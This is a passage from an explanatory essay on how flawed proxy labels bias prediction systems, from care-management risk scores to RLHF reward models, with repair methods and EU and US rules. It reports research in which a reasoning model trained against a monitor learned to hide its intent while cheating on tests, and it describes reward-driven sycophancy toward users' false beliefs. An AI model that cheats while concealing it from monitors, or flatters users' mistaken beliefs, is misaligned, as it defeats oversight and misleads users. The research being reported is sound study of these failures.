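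*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses grading alongside two other explanations for hallucination, citing a proof that no language model can be right about everything and evidence that raters reward agreement. It also cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether they are right on some kinds of question. This makes the grading explanation more plausible, because a model with some information about its own uncertainty could admit doubt if doing so earned more reward.

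### What diverse raters can correct

Raters sometimes disagree because they want different things, and here representative data matters. If all the raters come from one country, the reward model will learn that country's preferences about humour, directness or how to discuss religion. Adding the missing groups corrects this sampling fault but does not settle what to do when people disagree. If 60% of raters prefer blunt advice and 40% prefer gentle advice, a single reward model will favour blunt advice unless it is given information about who is asking. Someone must decide whether that is acceptable, much as lung researchers had to decide how much weight to give each group when defining normal lung function. OpenAI acknowledged after its sycophantic update that a single default personality cannot suit everyone.

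A more diverse group of raters can also correct mistakes that only some raters make. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might reward agreement with a false belief. One is that the raters share the belief, and adding people who don't share it would help. The other is that agreement seems kinder or more supportive, even to a rater who knows that the user is wrong. If most people react this way, a broader sample of raters will still reward agreement.

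Balancing the opinions in the data does not remove the second kind of error. Suppose half the users hold one view of a disputed claim and half hold the opposite view, and raters prefer the response that agrees with the user 60% of the time, whichever view the user holds. The ratings will be balanced on the claim, but the reward model will still learn to give higher scores to responses that agree with the user.

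The same researchers suspect that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because that person is especially likely to share the mistaken belief. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings work this way. Having other people rate the responses might therefore help more than diversifying the users, but this is untested.

Errors can also be widespread because raters work under the same conditions. In Wen's experiments, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after the models were trained, depending on the task and reward. The result therefore wasn't due to a few gullible people, although the faults in the set-up may have exaggerated it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to look for another such source of bias, shifts in the raters' state while they work.

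A representative group of raters can produce a worse training target than an unrepresentative one. Suppose experts always reject a certain wrong answer, but other people find it more convincing and choose it over the right one 60% of the time. If 20% of the raters are experts, the wrong answer wins 48% of comparisons. If 10% are experts, it wins 54%, and the reward model learns to prefer it. On technical questions, far fewer than 10% of a representative sample would be experts. Such a sample is useful for finding out what people want, but not which answer is right.

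### Learning more than the labels contain

A model does not always inherit all the errors in its labels. In experiments reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a large model trained on the answers of a smaller, less accurate one often became more accurate than its teacher. The smaller model stood in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests that a student that is 60% accurate can learn from a teacher that is 70% accurate and reach 75% because each model has knowledge that the other lacks.

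The result is consistent with the claim that a model fitted to a wrong label converges on that label, though the two seem to conflict. Suppose a teacher labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 70% of them right. It mislabels every sarcastic review, and these make up 10% of the total. Its other mistakes, on 20% of all reviews, are random.

A flexible student model with enough data will learn the most common label for each kind of review. That label is correct for ordinary reviews, because correct labels outnumber the teacher's random mistakes, but it is always wrong for sarcastic ones. The student therefore approaches 90% accuracy, above the teacher's 70%, but makes all of the teacher's systematic mistakes. More labels from the same teacher would not raise its accuracy above 90%.

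A student may do better than this if it already understands sarcasm and stops training before it fits the teacher's labels closely. This advantage comes from what the student learned elsewhere. Large language models could have it because they have read far more than any rater, but researchers cannot count on it. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained by weak teachers still do worse than models trained on correct labels, partly because, according to recent theory, students inherit systematic mistakes. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, for its own mathematical model, that training on biased weak labels does not generally converge on the right answer.

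*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that the student model often did worse than its weaker teachers when the data changed between settings. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that most earlier work assumed clean data, whereas real labels often have biases tied to particular groups, such as certain patients in medicine.

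For training on human ratings, the question is therefore whether raters' mistakes are closer to random slips or to the misread sarcasm. Sycophancy looks closer to the misread sarcasm. The user's belief is usually clear from the prompt, so a model can learn that raters reward agreement with it.

### Where the clinical comparison breaks down

A clinical risk score ranks existing patients. The cost-based score in care management ranked some patients wrongly, but it did not change which illnesses they had. An AI system trained on a reward model, by contrast, produces the responses that the model scores. If the reward model overrates some kind of response, training makes that kind more common, so even a small error in the label can come to dominate the system's behaviour.

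Suppose that a user holds a false belief and the original model agrees with it 30% of the time. Raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one in 60% of comparisons, and all responses of the same kind have the same score. A model that only predicted raters' choices would correctly report 60%. In training, let *β* be the strength of the reward relative to the penalty for departing from the original model. Under the standard formula that Shapira's team uses, the odds of agreement after ideal training are

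odds before training × (0.6/0.4)^*β*

The table shows the resulting share of responses that agree with the false belief. In the last column, the raters have the opposite preference and choose the correction 60% of the time.

| Strength of training, *β* | Raters slightly prefer agreement | Raters slightly prefer correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.7% |

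Collecting more ratings would measure the 60% more precisely but would not stop the rise to 96%. The last column shows that the same process is very useful when raters are right more often than chance, even if only slightly.

When Shapira and colleagues used reward models to select responses, choosing from more responses made the selected answer more sycophantic on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic where it scored correction higher. Strong optimization can still increase sycophancy when corrections score higher on average, because a few agreeing responses may have exceptionally high scores. But optimization cannot amplify sycophancy if the original model never agrees with a false belief.

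Training can also lead a system to produce outputs unlike any that were rated. Gao and colleagues give the example of raters who prefer longer answers because, among the answers they see, the longer ones are better. A reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, and training a system on those scores can then produce answers far longer than anyone wants. New ratings of those answers would correct the mistake because raters can see that they are too long, but new ratings would repeat any error that came from the raters being fooled.

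The contrast with medicine has exceptions. The hypothetical radiotherapy model described earlier changed which patients survived, and those changes appeared to confirm its predictions. AI developers also don't have to rely on one label. OpenAI combined several reward signals, and the main one had restrained sycophancy until the update weakened its influence. The clinical cases are good evidence that more data does not repair a faulty label, but they probably understate how much harm such a label can do once a system is trained to maximize it.

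## Methods for choosing, checking and repairing a target

Developers can often reduce the error in a target, but only with information that the faulty labels do not contain. This information may come from a clear statement of the decision, a second measure, a small set of true outcomes, or an assumption about the errors in the labels.

### Writing down the intended outcome

The easiest method is to have the people who will make the decision define the outcome before anyone looks at the available data. Without that definition, nobody can check for what Tal calls target specification bias. A useful definition names the patients, the event, the period and the treatment they would receive. For the pneumonia model, "risk of death" is too vague. If the outcome is defined as "the chance that this patient would die within 30 days if sent home", then records of deaths after intensive care are clearly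 the wrong data.

Even outcomes that sound simple require a choice of target. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) points out that a lender who wants to predict default must decide how many months of missed payments count as default. An employer hiring salespeople could predict their sales, how well they work with colleagues or whether customers enjoy dealing with them.

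A written definition of the target does not provide the data to measure it. It can also hide a disagreement if it uses a word such as "need". One manager of a care programme may take "need" to mean the sickest patients, and another the patients a nurse could help most. Asking both to rank the same ten invented patients would show the difference before anyone trained a model.

### Comparing several plausible labels

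If several labels seem reasonable, developers can train a model on each and compare the people each model selects, as Obermeyer's team did with three labels in care management. Watson-Daniels and colleagues extend the comparison to every weighted average of the models' predictions. For each patient, they search for the weights that give the best and worst rank. A patient who gets a place under every weighting is a stable choice. They call a patient flippable if the weighting determines whether that patient gets a place.

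Suppose that three patients have these predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Patient | Predicted cost | Predicted illness | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Carla | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

If there is only one place, Ana gets it when the label is cost, and Carla gets it when the label is illness. Ben gets it when the label combines the two and illness has between about 43% and 80% of the weight. If there are two places, Ben gets one under every weighting, so the choice of label affects only Ana and Carla.

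Watson-Daniels and colleagues applied the method to the public version of the care-management data. Switching between the three labels changed many more selections than switching between models that predicted the same label almost equally well, but a sizeable group of patients stayed selected under every weighting. The team also searched for the weights that would put the most Black patients in the top 3%, and found 95% on chronic conditions, 5% on total cost and 0% on avoidable cost. That is nearly the same as using chronic conditions alone, so blending the labels added little here.

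The method assumes that every candidate label has some merit. If all of them understate illness in people who seldom see a doctor, one of the sickest patients can be left out under every weighting. Choosing weights to maximize one group's share is also a different goal from identifying who needs care.

Developers can also combine the labels statistically. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) proposes a measurement model, like the one fitted to the arrest data, that estimates health from several recorded indicators instead of one. This reduces errors specific to one indicator. But costs, diagnoses and prescriptions all fall when someone cannot get an appointment, so the model could overestimate that person's health.

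### Collecting true outcomes for a small subset

A small number of true outcomes can correct a large number of cheap labels. Suppose that an analyst wants a group's average need, has a proxy label for everyone, and measures true need in a random subset. The corrected estimate is

average proxy label in the whole group + average of (true need − proxy label) in the subset

The second term estimates the proxy label's average error, so the correction works even if that error is large. Suppose true need and the proxy each have a standard deviation of 10, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 4. With 100,000 proxy labels and 400 true ones, the corrected average is about as precise as one based on 2,400 true labels alone. If the difference varied as much as true need, the proxy labels would add almost no precision.

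*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) discusses more general versions of this correction that also work for regressions and for labels produced by language models. They require no assumptions about the errors in the imperfect labels, but the analyst must know each record's chance of being selected to receive a true label. Because true labels may be too difficult or expensive to collect, the paper develops an alternative that uses several imperfect measurements instead.

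Checking a label means finding out which cases it gets wrong as well as how often. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) compared an AI system's labels for remote jobs with a field that employers had filled in. A regression coefficient that should have been 0.150 came out at 0.086 with the AI labels. It rose to 0.128 when the same number of remote jobs were missed at random. About two-thirds of the bias therefore came from which jobs the AI system missed, and a third from how many. This is one label in one dataset, but it suggests that a subset used to check labels should be large and varied enough to show where the errors fall.

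A subset of patients whose true outcome has been measured can help developers choose a model, even if it is too small to train one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest using it to check which inputs improve predictions of that outcome. The subset has to be random, but people who agree to a long or unpleasant test may differ from those who refuse. Some targets, such as how a treated patient would have fared at home, cannot be measured at all, so a hospital would need a randomized trial or a credible causal analysis.

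### Sensitivity analysis when true outcomes are missing

Analysts who cannot collect true outcomes can still calculate how much a given amount of label error could change their conclusions. Suppose a clinic has records on 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a recorded diagnosis. A model flagged 200 people, including 60 of those 100, so its true positive rate appears to be 60%. But doctors may have missed up to 50 more cases. If there were 50 and the model flagged them all, its actual rate is 110 out of 150, or 73%. If it flagged none of them, the rate is 60 out of 150, or 40%. Records on a million people, kept in the same way, would give the same range.

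*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) automates this calculation for many fairness measures and several kinds of error at once. The analyst draws a diagram of how the label arises and sets a limit on the error. A solver then finds the highest and lowest values of the fairness measure that are consistent with the data. The method needs only each person's group, label and prediction, so an outside auditor could use it without seeing the model.

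The ranges can be very wide. In census data on income, the researchers allowed up to 5% of labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing. In the worst case, the gap in error rates between groups reached its maximum, even though they had trained the model to equalize those rates. Across 14 standard datasets, comparisons of selection rates were less sensitive to such problems than comparisons that use the outcome, but selection rates do not measure whether the right people were selected.

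Adding assumptions narrows the range, but the assumptions may be false. In the clinic example, suppose doctors were equally likely to miss a case whether or not the model flagged it. The true positive rate is then exactly 60%, however many cases they missed. Fawkes and colleagues found that a similar assumption narrowed the false negative rate to a single value in data on reoffending. They warn that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security and advise analysts to start with as few as possible.

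Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, use a second label to test the first. The second label must depend on the intended outcome and must not differ by group among people with the same true outcome. If Black and White patients with equal scores were equally healthy, they would have the same average on this second label. A difference is evidence that the score treats equally healthy people unequally. The absence of a difference is less informative, because a noisy label can hide one. In their simulations, when two labels both met these conditions, the noisier one showed a smaller gap for the same bias.

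The team tried this on the public care-management data, using chronic conditions to test a model trained on cost. Without race as an input, White patients had higher costs than Black patients with the same score, and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race made the costs roughly equal, which a developer might have mistaken for a repair. But it also widened the gap in chronic conditions, as expected from the invented example of under-diagnosed diabetes.

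The test requires at least one unbiased label, and Mhasawade and colleagues leave open how to find a biased label without one. They treat the number of chronic conditions as unbiased, although that number depends on which conditions doctors diagnosed.

### Removing inputs and replacing instruments

Developers who must use a poor label can leave out inputs that reflect its error, such as past spending when cost stands in for need. To decide which inputs to leave out, they need outside evidence about the intended outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study in which researchers used mobile phone movement to estimate how much people were actually speeding. Police issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods even after the researchers accounted for these estimates.

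Without such evidence, developers can simulate the true outcome, as Zanger-Tishler's team did for reoffending. The team advises particular caution with inputs that have no direct bearing on the risk. Leaving out such an input can fail because the remaining inputs may still reveal it, as the embeddings of applications revealed gender, or because it may have contained useful information about the outcome.

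Replacing the measuring instrument addresses an error at its source. Measuring cystatin C did this for estimates of kidney function, where the error was in an input. To address an error in a label the same way, researchers could give everyone a blood test for diabetes instead of relying on past diagnoses. They should test a new instrument against a trusted reference in each group, because it may also have faults. However, no such instrument or agreed reference exists for quantities such as need or helpfulness.

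### Testing validity as social scientists do

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or political ideology. They call these things constructs, and they test each measure in several ways because no single test is decisive. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) recommends the same approach for the targets of algorithms. The table applies five of its tests to health-care cost as a measure of need.

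| Kind of validity | Question | Result for cost |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes, because sick people tend to cost more |
| Content | Does it cover the whole construct? | No, because untreated illness may cost little |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the construct? | Largely, because cost and illness are highly correlated |
| Discriminant | Does it avoid picking up other things? | No, because equally ill Black patients cost $1,801 less a year |
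| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Sicker Black patients miss places in the programme |

Cost passes the two tests a developer is most likely to run. It would be a valid measure of how much care people use, so the result depends on whether the developer names the right construct before testing.

These tests require other measures and some theory about what should and should not affect the construct. They have no fixed threshold for passing, and measures that share the same error can appear to confirm each other. For example, a count of doctor visits would correlate with cost partly because both are low for people who cannot reach a doctor.

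### Ratings, confidence and held-out measures in AI training

For chatbots, the closest equivalent to collecting a true outcome is to ask people to rate advice after they have seen its results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *RLHS*, using simulated settings such as a chatbot that helps customers choose a product. Training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied during the conversation but left them with worse purchases. Models trained on ratings that evaluators gave after seeing a simulated outcome served customers better, including in a test with human participants.

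Basing labels on outcomes works when the outcomes arrive soon and people can recognize them. A customer will notice that a television lacks a feature a chatbot promised. But someone who accepts a false account of history may never find out, and the consequences of medical or financial advice can take years to appear. Simulating outcomes is faster, but any errors in the simulation become part of the label.

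A different repair gives models credit for stating their uncertainty accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. Stating full confidence earns 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, which averages −0.4. Stating a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.09 on average, the highest possible for that answer. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the best average reward is *p*², so the model also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right. In the experiments, this reward made stated confidence much more accurate without reducing the share of right answers, whereas ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made confidence less accurate.

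The method removes the incentive to bluff but does not correct wrong labels in the answer key. If the key contains a common misconception, a model will score highest by stating that misconception with high confidence.

Developers can also keep some measures of the intended outcome out of training and use them only to check the result. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) shows why. A language model acting as a monitor read another model's written reasoning during programming tasks and detected many attempts to cheat on the tests. After heavy training with the monitor's verdict as part of the reward, the second model learned to hide its intentions in its reasoning and continued to cheat, so the monitor became unreliable.

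Held-out measures also become less reliable if developers keep using them to choose models. Suppose 20 versions of a model are equally good and the check has a standard error of one point. On average, the version with the highest result will look almost two points better than it is. A larger test reduces this chance error but does not correct bias in the check itself. The people responsible must also be willing to act on a bad result. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but the company released it anyway.

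### What European and American rules require

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the data behind high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Developers must also state their assumptions, in particular about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". They must examine the data for biases that could harm people's health or rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to reduce them.

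Only the clause about assumptions could reveal a wrong target. A developer of a care-management score would have to state the assumption that cost measures need, and a regulator could then ask for evidence. But the clause does not prescribe a test of the assumption, and a developer who responds only by adding more people from a disadvantaged group could make the problem worse if those people's labels are wrong. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* proposes profiles that describe several kinds of bias in a dataset.

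These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The American rule on health-care discrimination focuses on the inputs to decision tools. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each one. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that the rule covers hospitals, other providers and health insurers, and that it also bans discrimination through decision tools in general.

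The duty to identify a tool would apply to the care-management algorithm because it used age and sex, though not race. The label, which caused the racial bias, would not have triggered that duty. After identifying a tool, an organisation could change the label as part of its efforts to reduce discrimination, but the National Law Review notes that the regulator did not prescribe specific measures. Having a process for evaluating tools, such as asking developers for information or reading the medical literature, counts in an organisation's favour.

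Organisations had to comply by 1 May 2025, but the American College of Radiology reported that enforcement was uncertain because of changing priorities, a major reorganisation of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the removal of several online compliance guides. HHS (2026), which issued the rule, announced in June 2026 that a federal court had struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but that its core protections remained in effect. The section on decision tools does not concern gender identity, so it appears to remain in effect.

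A separate change may matter more for biased labels. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that in July 2026 HHS removed liability for disparate impact, meaning discriminatory effects regardless of purpose, from its rules under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The change took effect immediately, without public consultation. It did not alter the section on decision tools, but biased labels usually harm a group unintentionally, and HHS has stopped pursuing that kind of discrimination under Title VI.

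### Every repaired label is still a proxy

These methods only replace one proxy with another, and somebody still has to choose the new one. Chronic conditions are a proxy for need, ratings given after a purchase are a proxy for a customer's interests, and even measured filtration is a proxy for how a kidney patient will fare.

Some proxies are better than others. A replacement label only has to lead to better decisions than the current one, and true outcomes for a subset of cases, or a second label with different faults, can provide evidence that it does. Without such evidence, sensitivity analysis can at least show whether a plausible amount of error would change the decision.

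Choosing a label is harder to avoid, but how much the choice matters varies. Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest measuring how many of the selected people would be selected under every reasonable label. The choice matters little if nearly all of them would be, but if few would be, the organisation has reason to deliberate further or to doubt whether it should use a predictive model at all. It would also struggle to justify refusing someone who would have been selected under an equally reasonable label.

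Evidence can settle part of the disagreement. A trial could show which patients a care programme is most effective at keeping out of hospital, but the programme's managers and patients would still have to decide whether its main purpose is to prevent hospital stays.
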